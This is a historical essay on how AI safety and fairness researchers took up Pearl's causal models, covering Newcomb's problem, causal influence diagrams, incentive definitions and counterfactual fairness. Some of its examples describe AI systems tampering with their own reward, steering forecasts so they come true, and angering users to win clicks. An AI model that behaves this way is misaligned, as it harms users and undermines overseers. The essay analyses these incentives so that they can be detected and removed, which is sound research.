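In a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, a predictor that has almost always been right sets out two boxes and leaves. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Decision theorists have disagreed since 1969 about whether you should take only the opaque box or both.

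Evidential decision theorists take one box, because people who do so nearly always end up rich. Causal decision theorists take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, wrote the two rules in Pearl's notation. Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation concerned with AI safety. With x for an outcome and u(x) for its value, the rules are:

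- Evidential: choose the action a with the highest Σ_x u(x) P(x | a)
- Causal: choose the action a with the highest Σ_x u(x) P(x | do(a))

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, used the same pair of rules and spelled out where they differ. Let s be a hidden state, such as the contents of the opaque box. Then

P(x | a) = Σ_s P(x | s, a) P(s | a)

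P(x | do(a)) = Σ_s P(x | s, a) P(s)

The second line is the adjustment formula from the hospital example, with the contents of the box in place of the severity of the illness. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. The expected winnings are then:

| Rule | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 |
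| Causal | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The causal rule always favours taking both boxes by exactly $1,000, however good the predictor is.

In other problems, the evidential rule seems to give the wrong answer. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess and 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum lowers the risk in both groups, but most chewers carry the gene, so deciding to chew is evidence of having it. Following the evidential rule means avoiding gum, for the same reason that a helpful treatment looked harmful in the raw hospital data.

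### What Yudkowsky took from Pearl, and what he added

*Timeless Decision Theory* has a section on Pearl's *Causality* (2000), whose arguments Yudkowsky calls "extremely compelling". He takes from it causal graphs, the rule that an intervention cuts the arrows into a variable, and the reading of each equation as an assignment in a computer program.

An online discussion, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, gives one reason why such a theory needs causality. Suppose an agent can choose any number and receives that number as its reward. It works out that choosing 7 is worth 7, and then considers 6. It knows that it always picks the best option, so it infers that if it picked 6, 6 would have to be worth at least 7. This is valid reasoning from evidence, but the conclusion is false. Treating the choice as an intervention avoids the problem, because do(6) cuts the link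 between the agent's reasons and its action, so imagining that choice gives the agent no information about what 6 is worth.

Yudkowsky, however, thought that Pearl's graphs lacked a way to show that separate machines are doing the same calculation. In his example, two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are each about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both but have not done the multiplication yourself. You know that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of one half. In an ordinary causal graph, nothing connects the two machines once you know their full initial states, so their displays should be independent, and the chance that both show 669,186 should be one quarter. But the chance is one half, because both machines are doing the same calculation.

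He solved this by adding a node for the unknown result of the calculation, with an arrow to each display. He then treated an agent's decision as the result of a calculation too. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect run the same calculation as the agent, so the node has arrows to both the agent's choice and the contents of the box. The post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* sums up the theory as advice to choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". An agent that follows this advice takes one box. It also chews gum, because its decision has no effect on its genes.

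### Agents inside their environment

Everitt, Leike and Hutter had a related concern about agents that are part of the world they act on. Most AI research treats an agent as separate from its environment, which is accurate for a chess program but not for a robot. Other agents may be able to predict what a robot will do, for instance by reading its source code. Its actions then both change the world and provide evidence about it.

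They extended the two rules to agents that make a series of decisions. The causal rule has one natural extension, but the evidential rule has two, because an agent can treat either its next action or its whole future plan as evidence. In one of their examples, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and a doctor can test for it and remove it. An agent that treats its whole plan as evidence plans not to stroke any kitten it meets and takes this as a sign that it is healthy, so it doesn't go to the doctor, whereas an agent that treats only its next action as evidence does.

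Everitt and colleagues take their do-operator from the second edition of Pearl's *Causality* (2009) and their version of the causal decision rule from a 1982 article by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Their work began at a workshop sponsored by MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation. They cite Yudkowsky's theory as a recent attempt to go further, though one that nobody had yet fully formalised. They agree with him that Pearl's graphs leave out logical connections, such as the one between two copies of a program that play a game against each other.

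They also found that the causal rule's decisions can depend on how the model represents uncertainty. Two models can give identical probabilities for everything the agent does and sees but lead it to different decisions, because one represents some uncertainty as a hidden state and the other represents it as random noise. They knew of no general principle for choosing between the two.

### Influence diagrams

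The other source of CIDs was research on decision-making outside AI safety. In 1966, the decision analyst Ronald Howard asked how much a person should pay to learn a fact before making a choice. In 1984, he and James Matheson described influence diagrams, which add nodes for decisions and utilities to a graph of uncertain quantities. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended the diagrams in 2003 to games with several players.

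The arrows of an influence diagram need not be causal. Many analysts required only that everything a decision affects lie downstream of it, which is enough for finding the best decision. Some of them also disagreed with Pearl about causation. In 1995, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter objected that the meaning of an intervention is sometimes unclear, for example when one imagines changing a person's sex. They proposed defining causes through explicit decisions instead. In 2002, Philip Dawid objected that counterfactuals require a modeller to invent exact equations that perhaps nobody knows.

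These researchers had ties to the causality community in machine learning. Dawid and Heckerman contributed to NeurIPS workshops on causality, and Steffen Lauritzen, who helped work out which observations in an influence diagram are useless, co-organised the 2009 Dagstuhl seminar.

### How the two lines met

Tom Everitt, the first author of the 2015 paper, went on to study reward tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the signal that measures its performance. In 2018, he and Marcus Hutter modelled the problem with ordinary causal graphs. These graphs don't mark which variable the agent chooses or which one it tries to maximise, so Everitt and Hutter had to supplement them with separate theorems.

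CIDs removed this difficulty. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, credit Howard and Matheson and also Koller and Milch for the diagrams, and Pearl for the causal meaning of the arrows. A CID has three kinds of node:

- decision nodes, whose values the agent chooses
- utility nodes, whose sum the agent tries to maximise
- chance nodes, for everything else

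An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides. The modeler specifies a probability distribution for every node except the decision nodes. The agent then chooses a policy, a rule for what to do given each possible observation. An optimal agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

The main example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat to be fit. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the program can't observe directly. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone.

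| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Activity → fitness | Exercise affects fitness |
| Calories → fitness | So does the recommended diet |
| Activity → step count | Active people take more steps |
| Tracker software → step count | Better software counts more accurately |
| Step count → distance estimate | The estimate uses only the step count |
| Step count → calories, distance estimate → calories | The program sees both numbers |

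Everitt and colleagues took influence diagrams, which decision analysts had used to improve their clients' decisions, and used them to predict what a trained system would do. They did this by working out which variables the system would benefit from observing or controlling.

### Observation incentives

In the 2019 definition, an agent has an observation incentive for a variable X if it can get a strictly higher expected utility when it sees X before deciding than when it doesn't. Let D be the decision, and let V* be the expected utility of the best policy. The condition is

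V*(with an arrow X → D) > V*(without that arrow)

Suppose that people are equally likely to be active or inactive, that the program scores 1 if its recommendation suits the person and 0 if not, and that the step count correctly indicates which type a person is 80% of the time. With no information, the best possible average score is 0.5. With the step count, it is 0.8. Adding the distance estimate leaves it at 0.8, because the estimate contains no information that the step count doesn't. If the program could observe activity directly, it would score 1. It therefore has an observation incentive for the step count and for activity, but not for the distance estimate.

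One can find this out from the graph alone. A graph allows an observation incentive for X if and only if X is d-connected to some utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. (Two variables are d-connected if they are not d-separated.) In symbols, with U for the utility nodes, desc(D) for everything downstream of D, and Pa_D for the variables the agent observes:

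X ⊥̸ U ∩ desc(D) | {D} ∪ Pa_D \ {X}

The step count passes the test because activity links it to fitness. The distance estimate fails because its only connection to activity runs through the step count, which the program already has. By 2001, others had proved that an observation that fails the test is useless. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues added the converse, that any variable that passes is useful under some choice of probabilities.

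### Intervention incentives

An agent has an intervention incentive on X if it could get a higher expected utility by choosing how X behaves, as well as making its usual decision. Formally, a "soft" intervention c replaces the probability distribution of X given its direct causes with any other distribution. The condition is

max over π and c of V(π, c) > max over π of V(π)

where π is a policy and V its expected utility.

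The graphical test first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the previous test. In the example, this removes the arrow from the distance estimate to the recommendation. The graph allows an intervention incentive on X if and only if the reduced graph has a directed path X ⇢ U, a sequence of arrows leading forwards from X to a utility node.

If the path avoids the decision, the agent would gain from direct control. For example, exercise makes people fit regardless of what the program recommends. If the path goes through the decision, the agent can gain from better information. With the numbers above, new tracker software that made the step count right 90% of the time would raise the best score from 0.8 to 0.9.

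A program can have an incentive to observe something but no incentive to control it. Dirty gym clothes are a sign of exercise that a step counter might miss, so seeing them could be useful, but dirtying someone's clothes doesn't make them fit. This example also shows why every arrow has to be causal. If the arrow from exercise to dirty clothes were reversed, the graph could still fit the same data and the program's best recommendations would not change. But the reversed graph would have a directed path from dirty clothes to fitness, which would wrongly suggest that the program could gain by controlling how dirty the clothes are.

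Everitt and colleagues also applied observation incentives to fairness, using the Berkeley admissions dispute.

### A question-answering system

The 2019 paper's main safety example is a system that only answers questions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such systems as a possibly safer way to use a very capable AI, since they affect the world only through their answers. But people act on those answers, so if a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may pull out and make the prediction come true.

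Suppose the company has a 30% chance of going bankrupt this week if nobody hears a forecast. A forecast of bankruptcy would raise the chance to 90%, and a forecast of survival would lower it to 20%. The system gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if it predicts bankruptcy and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it predicts survival. The best policy is therefore to predict bankruptcy, which is likely to ruin a company that would probably have survived without a forecast.

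In the causal influence diagram, the answer is the decision and the reward is the utility. An arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world because people read the answer. The question, the answer and the state of the world all have arrows to the reward because together they determine whether the answer is correct. The path from the state of the world to the reward creates an intervention incentive, and the arrow from the answer to the state of the world lets the system act on that incentive.

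Stuart Armstrong had proposed a remedy in 2017, which he called a counterfactual oracle. After someone submits a question, a biased coin decides between two modes. In read mode, people read the answer, and the reward is 0 whether or not it is correct. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, and a machine sets the reward by comparing the answer with the truth once the truth is known.

| | Ordinary system | Read mode | Reward mode |
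|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow from answer to state of the world | Present | Present | Cut |
| Arrows into reward | Present | Cut | Present |
| Incentive to influence the world | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ability to influence the world | Yes | Yes | No |

In reward mode, the company's chance of bankruptcy stays at 30%. Predicting survival gets an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and predicting bankruptcy gets −0.4. In read mode, both answers get zero reward. If the system can't tell which mode it is in, predicting survival is the better policy no matter how rarely the coin selects reward mode.

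The drawback of this remedy is that the system learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Such a prediction is a poor guide to a stock price, for example, if many traders will act on the forecast. The remedy also works only if the arrows are actually cut. An employee who secretly reads the answers in reward mode would restore the arrow from the answer to the world and bring back the original problem.

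Armstrong had already worked out the remedy without a CID, and Everitt and colleagues say that their method re-establishes earlier findings. The method's advantage is that the same two tests apply to any problem with a single decision, whereas earlier safety researchers had often built a new mathematical model for each kind of incentive.

### Why the definitions changed

The 2019 definitions counted too many things as incentives. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues, including Everitt, pointed out that a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could cause it. A pilot would have an observation incentive for the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. Neither incentive helps predict what the program or the pilot will do.

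They therefore defined two narrower incentives. A control incentive exists if the agent's decision can affect its utility by way of X. A response incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, changing X would change the agent's decision in at least some situations. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) kept both ideas but renamed the first "instrumental control incentive". For the 2019 concepts, it went back to the decision analysts' names, "value of information" and "value of control".

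| Name in 2021 | Name when introduced | Question | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observation incentive (2019) | Would the agent gain by seeing X? | X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of D |
| Value of control | Intervention incentive (2019) | Would the agent gain if it could set X? | X ⇢ U in the reduced graph |
| Instrumental control incentive | Control incentive (2020) | Can the agent's decision affect its utility through X? | D ⇢ X ⇢ U |
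| Response incentive | Response incentive (2020) | Would a change in X change the best decision? | X ⇢ D in the reduced graph |

Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants her students to do well in a test. Her choice affects attendance, which affects the results, so she has a control incentive on attendance. She would like to know how many students will fall ill, but she can't know this in advance, so she has no response incentive for it. She does know how many graduate students are in the class, and may take this into account.

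The new definitions depend more heavily on Pearl's theory. The value of control compares the results of interventions, which belong to the second level of his hierarchy. An instrumental control incentive needs a nested counterfactual, written U_{X_d}. This is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under a different decision d, while everything else responded to the decision actually made. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some d,

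E[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E[U | pa_D]

where pa_D is what the agent has observed.

Suppose a program chooses posts for a social media user and gets a reward for each click. Political posts make the user angry. She clicks on 50% of political posts when calm and 80% when angry, but on 60% of other posts in either mood. The best policy is to show political posts, for a click rate of 80%. If she saw the same political posts but stayed as calm as other posts would have left her, the click rate would fall to 50%. This difference means the program has an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood, because part of the value of political posts comes from making her angry.

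Carey and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the program for the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. For a user who was calm to begin with, political posts then score 0.5 and other posts 0.6, so the program shows the other posts. This change removes the path from posts through the user's changed mood to the reward.

Even without an incentive to change the user's opinions, the program might change them as a side effect of choosing posts for other reasons. The problem could also return if the prediction model was trained on data from users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed.

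The revised definition simplifies the question-answering example. It covers incentive and ability together by requiring a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. The ordinary system has such a path, but each mode of the counterfactual oracle breaks it.

Counterfactuals require equations as well as a graph, so the 2020 paper replaced the probabilities in the original model with a structural causal model (SCM). Its decision nodes have no equation until the agent chooses a policy. Dawid had sketched a similar model in 2002. The 2020 model also let the group connect response incentives to counterfactual fairness.

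### Who knows the graph?

All these results assume that someone has drawn the right graph. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues listed this as a limitation, but argued that people often know or can guess the rough structure of a situation even when they don't know the exact probabilities. The tests are also simple enough to repeat on several candidate graphs. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues added that the causal relations "often follow directly from the design choices" for an agent and its objective.

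The reply is convincing for the parts of the graph that engineers build, because they know what data a program receives and how the software calculates its reward. But the most important arrow in the example, from posts to people's opinions, isn't something engineers design. The designer of a recommendation program doesn't know how posts change opinions, just as the engineers at Bing didn't know how users choose what to click on.

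Reward tampering is harder still, because it often depends on an arrow that the designers did not know about. The 2019 paper mentions a demonstration that a certain sequence of moves in the game *Super Mario World* makes the machine run arbitrary code. In principle, an AI system could use such a flaw to rewrite its own score. A designer who had drawn the graph from the rules of the game would have left out the arrow from the player's moves to the scoring software, and the tests would have found no incentive to tamper with it. (Richens and Everitt's later theorem suggests another source for the graph, the agent itself.)

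Several other assumptions limit what the tests can establish:

- They show which incentives are possible, not which ones exist or how strong they are. A path in the graph may have a tiny effect or none.
- They describe a perfectly rational agent. Everitt and colleagues defend this as a limit that more intelligent systems approach.
- They cover a single decision, although that can be the choice of a whole policy.
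- They assume that the agent follows causal decision theory, because no information flows backwards from a decision to its causes.

The assumption about decision theory raises the disagreement over Newcomb's problem again. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues cited the 2015 paper to point out that not all agents reason causally, and suggested that agents that don't might need another theory of incentives. For example, an agent that followed Yudkowsky's theory could gain by influencing a predictor that had already made its prediction, but a standard CID has no arrow to represent this influence.

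### What the papers cite

The reference lists show how each work reached Pearl.

| Work | Works by Pearl that it cites |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2010) | His 1988 book on Bayesian networks and *Causality* (2000) |
| Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) | *Causality* (2009) |
| Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) | *Causality* (2009) and two co-written papers on d-separation, from 1988 and 1990 |
| Carey and colleagues (2020) | *Causality* (2009), a 2001 paper on direct and indirect effects, and a co-written paper from 1997 |
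| Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) | The same three works, and co-written papers from 1988 and 2001 |

None of the three papers on incentives cites *The Book of Why*, Pearl's articles about the limits of machine learning, a NeurIPS workshop on causality, or work on invariant risk minimisation or causal representation learning. The only work by Schölkopf they cite is the fairness paper that he and Janzing wrote with Kilbertus. They also don't cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read research agenda from 2016, so it is unlikely to have been the source of their causal models.

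Missing citations are weak evidence. Researchers cite a textbook for definitions even if a popular book or a talk first interested them in the subject, and the main paper on causal representation learning did not come out until 2021. The dates are better evidence, because Everitt was using Pearl's do-operator in 2015, three years before *The Book of Why*, and Yudkowsky was using Pearl's graphs in 2010, before Schölkopf's Posner lecture. Neither could have learned about causal models from the campaign of the late 2010s, though the campaign may have made other researchers more willing to read their work.

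Safety researchers and causal inference researchers also reached some results separately. Everitt and colleagues report that Bareinboim and his co-authors independently proved the theorem about useful observations in 2020, after the first version of the incentives paper was online.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues wrote that Pearl's treatment of causality had "by now largely become standard". Yet they still began their paper by explaining causal graphs and d-separation, as did other authors writing for machine learning researchers.

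## Did fairness and safety researchers influence each other?

Fairness and safety researchers both learned causal modelling from Pearl's work, but they could still have taken problems, examples or definitions from each other. By 2019, both groups were drawing causal graphs. Each group may have adopted them from Pearl's work separately, one may have borrowed from the other, or the late-2010s campaign for causality in machine learning may have pushed both to use them.

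| Evidence | Separate borrowing from Pearl | Borrowing from each other | A common push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Neither group waits for the other | One group starts after the other has published | Both start once the campaign is under way |
| Citations | Pearl's books | The other group's papers | Schölkopf, *The Book of Why*, the workshops |
| Acknowledgements | Nobody from the other group | People from the other group | People from the campaign |
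| Shared authors | None | Some | Some, who are also active in the campaign |
| Shared definitions | Only those in Pearl's books | Also some that one group invented | Ideas from the campaign, such as invariance |

More than one explanation can be true, since a group could take its mathematics from Pearl and its examples from a nearby colleague. A shared definition from Pearl's *Causality* is almost no evidence that one group influenced the other, because both had read the book. If one group uses and cites a definition that the other invented, that is stronger evidence.

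### Before 2019

Yudkowsky and Everitt were using Pearl's tools years before the fairness papers of 2017, so they could not have learned about them there. Nothing suggests that fairness researchers borrowed from the work on decision theory either, although they could have, since it was online first. The first researchers on causal fairness already knew Pearl's work well, so they did not need to learn about interventions from a paper on Newcomb's problem.

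The third explanation fits fairness better than safety because some of the first researchers on causal fairness, such as Silva and Schölkopf, were part of the campaign. Safety researchers had started using causal inference before the campaign and did not cite its main works.

The two groups were also unlikely to learn about each other's work through conference papers. By one count, 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2019 were about AI safety, or 0.3%. In 2020, 26 of 3,669 were. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, with fairness as a separate category, and may have misclassified some. But even if it missed two safety papers for each one it found, the share in 2019 would be only 1%.

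This limits how much shared attendance can explain but doesn't rule it out, since safety researchers could go to a conference without presenting a safety paper. The count also leaves out AAAI, a general AI conference where Chiappa published her work on path-specific fairness in 2019. Carey and colleagues presented their incentives paper at a safety workshop there a year later.

Up to 2018, the two groups therefore almost certainly got their causal tools separately. Some researchers may have read the other group's papers without citing them, but if so, it had no visible effect on their work.

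### Three versions of one paper

The best evidence of contact is the paper on observation and intervention incentives that Everitt and colleagues first put online in February 2019 and then revised several times. They worked at DeepMind, where Chiappa had written her paper on path-specific fairness a year earlier.

Fairness was in the paper from early on. An early version cites the original study of admissions at Berkeley, but only one paper on causal fairness, Chiappa's. In the version dated 13 March, Everitt and colleagues name fairness as one of two applications of their theory and thank 17 people for discussions or comments on drafts. Most are safety researchers, such as Stuart Armstrong, Paul Christiano and Victoria Krakovna, but the list also includes Chiappa and Ray Jiang, who worked with her on fairness at DeepMind.

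By its 9 September version, the paper cites seven works on causal graphs and discrimination: Pearl's *Causality*, the papers by Chiappa, Kusner's group, Kilbertus's group, and Mancuhan and Clifton, and two other papers from 2017.

The order of the citations suggests that the safety researchers learned of causal fairness through a colleague and read more widely afterwards. They may instead have first cited the newest paper they knew and added the rest when a reader complained. Either way, they knew the fairness literature by September 2019, and they had talked to one of its authors or shown her a draft by March.

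### Two universities

In the Berkeley case, the university admitted a larger share of its male applicants than of its female applicants because women applied more often to competitive departments. Pearl argued in *Causality* that this was not discrimination, since gender affected admission only through the applicant's choice of department. Everitt and colleagues point out that his argument assumes the university used that choice for an innocent reason, such as fitting the right number of students into each department.

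They imagine two universities that use department choice in exactly the same way but for different reasons. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 men and 100 women, all equally able, apply to each university, and that the admissions office sees only which department each person has chosen.

| | Department A | Department B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who apply | 80 | 20 | 100 |
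| Women who apply | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Places | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Men admitted, on average | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Women admitted, on average | 12 | 16 | 28 |

The first university has room for 60 students in department A and 20 in department B, and it wants to fill both. It chooses among each department's applicants by lottery. The second university can also take 80 students, but it must admit at least 20 to B to keep that department open. It secretly wants to admit as few women as possible. Since most applicants to A are men, it gives A the other 60 places, and it also chooses by lottery within each department.

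The two universities make the same decisions from the same information. Each admits 52% of the men and 28% of the women, and each treats men and women alike within a department. At both, the causal path from gender to admission runs through department choice.

The first university would gain nothing from seeing gender, because it can already fill its places. If the second could see gender, it would admit 60 men to A and 20 men to B, and the number of women would fall from 28 to none. Only the second university therefore has an observation incentive for gender.

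The causal influence diagrams lead to the same answer. In the first university's diagram, gender is linked to the utility node only through department choice. The university already sees that choice, which blocks the path. The second university's diagram also has an arrow straight from gender to utility, because the university cares about gender itself, and observing other variables cannot block that arrow. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the second university may be using department choice to infer gender, which may make it guilty of disparate treatment.

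| Test | First university | Second university |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails |
| Equal rates within each department | Passes | Passes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Fails |
| Path labels | Depends on the label | Depends on the label |
| No incentive to infer gender | Passes | Fails |

Both universities fail counterfactual fairness because a woman who applied to B might have applied to A if she had been a man, and would then have had a better chance.

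### Labels or incentives?

Chiappa's method can also separate the two universities, but only if someone labels the path through department choice "fair" for the first and "unfair" for the second. Everitt and colleagues offered their test as an alternative to labelling. It requires a person to know what the decision-maker is trying to achieve, instead of judging whether the path is fair.

They admit that an outsider may be unable to find this out, and that the difficulty is similar to that of labelling paths correctly. In a lawsuit, the university's aim would probably itself be in dispute. They reply that the developers of a machine learning system know its objective and inputs because they chose them.

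This is a reasonable answer, but knowing the objective is not enough to make the test reliable. Suppose the second university trains a program to imitate its past decisions. Those decisions depended on the applicant's department and chance, so knowing the applicant's gender would not help a program that already sees the department. The test therefore detects no incentive to infer gender, even though the program continues a policy that someone designed to keep women out.

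The test can also give a false alarm. In the red-car example, learning a driver's race would reduce the insurer's average squared error from 0.2 to 0, so the insurer has an observation incentive for race. But the prediction that uses race is the counterfactually fair one.

An incentive to learn a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for unfairness as most fairness researchers define it. But testing for that incentive detects decision-makers who would discriminate openly if given the chance, whom the other definitions miss.

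### Borrowing a definition

A year later, in 2020, the safety researchers adopted the definition of counterfactual fairness from the fairness literature. Carey and colleagues proved that an optimal policy can be counterfactually fair with respect to a protected attribute if and only if there is no response incentive on that attribute. The proof is straightforward because both definitions concern whether a decision would change if the attribute did.

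The result is useful because it connects counterfactual fairness to a graphical test. Kusner's group had shown that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only if the protected attribute affects it directly or indirectly. Checking for a response incentive shows where training rewards that unfairness, not just where it is possible.

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues gave the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. They assumed that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects the student's education and grades, and that gender has no effect on grades. A badly trained predictor could be unfair with respect to race or gender. Rewarding accuracy creates no incentive to use gender, but it does create one to use the school, and therefore to give different predictions to people whose race led them to different schools.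 Removing the school from the predictor's inputs would remove this incentive.

The 2019 test gives the opposite answer about race, because once the school is known, the applicant's race would not improve the prediction. The predictor therefore has no observation incentive for race. Carey and colleagues at first suggested counting a decision problem as unfair only if a protected attribute had both kinds of incentive. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote instead that response incentives were more closely related to counterfactual fairness than the value of information was. On this point, the safety researchers had moved from their own criterion towards one from the fairness literature.

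Safety researchers also discussed objections that fairness researchers had made to one another. Carey and colleagues cite the Kilbertus group's objection that counterfactual fairness classifies too many decisions as unfair, and Chiappa's remedy of counting only unfair causal paths. They thank Chiappa, as did Everitt and colleagues in 2021.

Safety researchers also used the concept. Everitt and colleagues note that an AI system should have a response incentive on its shutdown button, so that it stops when someone presses it. The graphical test that detects this desirable incentive is the same one that detects a worrying response incentive on race.

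We can be very confident that ideas passed from fairness researchers to safety researchers between 2019 and 2021, because the citations, the acknowledgements and the borrowed definition all support this. We are less sure how much difference these ideas made. Influence diagrams, interventions and the two tests of 2019 all had other sources, and the example of the question-answering system does not depend on ideas from fairness research. Without Chiappa and her colleagues, the theory of incentives would probably have had much the same mathematics but fewer applications.

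### Path-specific effects in safety

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) used path-specific effects to stop an agent from treating some part of the world as a means to an end. In its simplest example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead score each action as if the person had stayed put, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

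Let a be the action, ā a harmless default action and Z the person's position. The agent maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

which is the expected reward for a if the person were wherever they would have been under ā. Nabi and Shpitser's formula for direct discrimination contains the same kind of expression, E[Y(a, M(a′))].

The striking resemblance does not show that one group borrowed from the other. Farquhar and colleagues credit the definition to Pearl's 2001 paper, which the fairness researchers had also used, and they mention earlier uses of path-specific effects in medicine but not in fairness. One of the medical papers is by Nabi, Phyllis Kanki and Shpitser, though the citation gives Nabi's first name, Razieh, as her surname.

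However, Carey and Everitt had seen path-specific effects in the fairness literature before the 2022 paper. In 2020, Carey and colleagues discussed Chiappa's definition, then left a path-specific version of response incentives to future work. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues again left this to future work and cited Nabi and Shpitser. The 2022 paper applies the idea to a different incentive, the incentive to control something. They may well have become interested in path-specific effects through the fairness literature, even if they took the mathematics from Pearl.

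### A paper by both groups

In 2022 Carey and Everitt also published *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* with Chiappa and Carolyn Ashurst, whom they had thanked the year before. The paper examines how a model can be more unfair than the data it learned from. By their measure, a model introduces unfairness of its own if the difference between groups is larger in its predictions than in the training labels.

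In the red-car example, both races have the same average risk, so the difference in the labels is 0, but the insurer that ignores race predicts an average risk 0.8 higher for one of them. The prediction relies on a feature correlated with race, which is how *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* explains such cases.

The paper combines methods from the two groups. Its graphical conditions for introduced unfairness concern what training gives a model an incentive to do, as in the earlier work on incentives. It also defines a "path-specific introduced effect", the difference between a protected attribute's effect on the predictions and its effect on the labels, both measured along chosen paths. This extends the kind of definition that Chiappa and Nabi had used.

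### Did fairness researchers borrow from safety?

The joint paper is the clearest case of a fairness researcher using ideas about incentives from safety research. Other cases are harder to find. The main causal definitions of fairness date from 2017 and early 2018, before anyone had proposed observation or response incentives, so they could not have drawn on either concept. Nobody seems to have counted how often later papers and surveys on causal fairness cite the work on incentives.

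Safety researchers provide some indirect evidence. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues listed the existing uses of causal influence diagrams, including learning people's values, letting people interrupt a system, and preventing reward tampering. All six works they cited for these uses are about safety, and Everitt had co-written three of them. They hoped to contribute to "more fair and safe AI systems", so they had good reason to mention any application to fairness they knew of, even someone else's.

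Everitt and colleagues note that a 2020 paper by Bareinboim, a leading researcher on causal fairness, includes a version of the theorem about useful observations that covers agents making several decisions. They believe he worked independently of their group. If so, a specialist in both causal inference and fairness had not noticed the incentives paper, or at least had not needed it.

Fairness researchers also came to study incentives by another route. In 2019 Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the paper from Tübingen, joined John Miller and Smitha Milli in publishing a causal analysis of how people adapt their behaviour to a classifier. An applicant might study harder, for example, or only learn to look better on paper. Carey and colleagues cite the analysis for the argument that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions, which is another case of safety researchers citing a fairness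 researcher.

Fairness and safety researchers have certainly worked together since 2022, because they have co-written a paper in that time. The influence on fairness research as a whole was probably small, though a systematic search of later citations could show otherwise.

### People who link the groups

Nearly all the evidence of contact between fairness and safety researchers involves Chiappa on the fairness side and Everitt and Carey on the safety side. A few other people also connected fairness, safety and causal machine learning.

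Shpitser was in contact with the safety community earlier than Chiappa. In the early 2010s he commented on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky and others discussed decision theory, and argued against evidential decision theory with medical examples like the hospital one. He had studied under Pearl, so he brought knowledge of causal inference to the forum rather than learning it there. His influence on the later incentives research is easier to trace through his publications. Farquhar and colleagues use a 2005 theorem by Chen Avin, Shpitser and Pearl to show that experiments usually cannot reveal the path-specific effects in their problem when it lasts more than one step.

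David Krueger, who later co-wrote the position paper on ordinary probability and causal inference, connects safety research to the wider campaign more than to fairness research. In 2020 he, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (who had co-written the 2015 paper on decision theory with Everitt) studied systems that cause distribution shift themselves, for example by changing what their users like. Farquhar and colleagues reused a simulation from that study, in which users grow more interested in whatever topics a program shows them. Removing the program's incentive to change users' tastes slowed the change but didn't stop it, because even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat.

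Distribution shift was a central concern of Schölkopf and the other researchers who promoted causality in machine learning, so Krueger's project is a sign that the problems they worked on, if not their methods, were reaching safety researchers by 2020. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem about what an agent must know to cope with such shifts is a stronger sign.

Yoshua Bengio was central to the campaign for causal methods in machine learning before he turned to safety. He co-wrote the 2021 programme for causal representation learning, began to work on the dangers of AI in 2023, and founded LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, in 2025. Its main project, which he calls a Scientist AI, is a system that would propose theories to explain the data and estimate the probability of each answer to a question, but would have no goals of its own.

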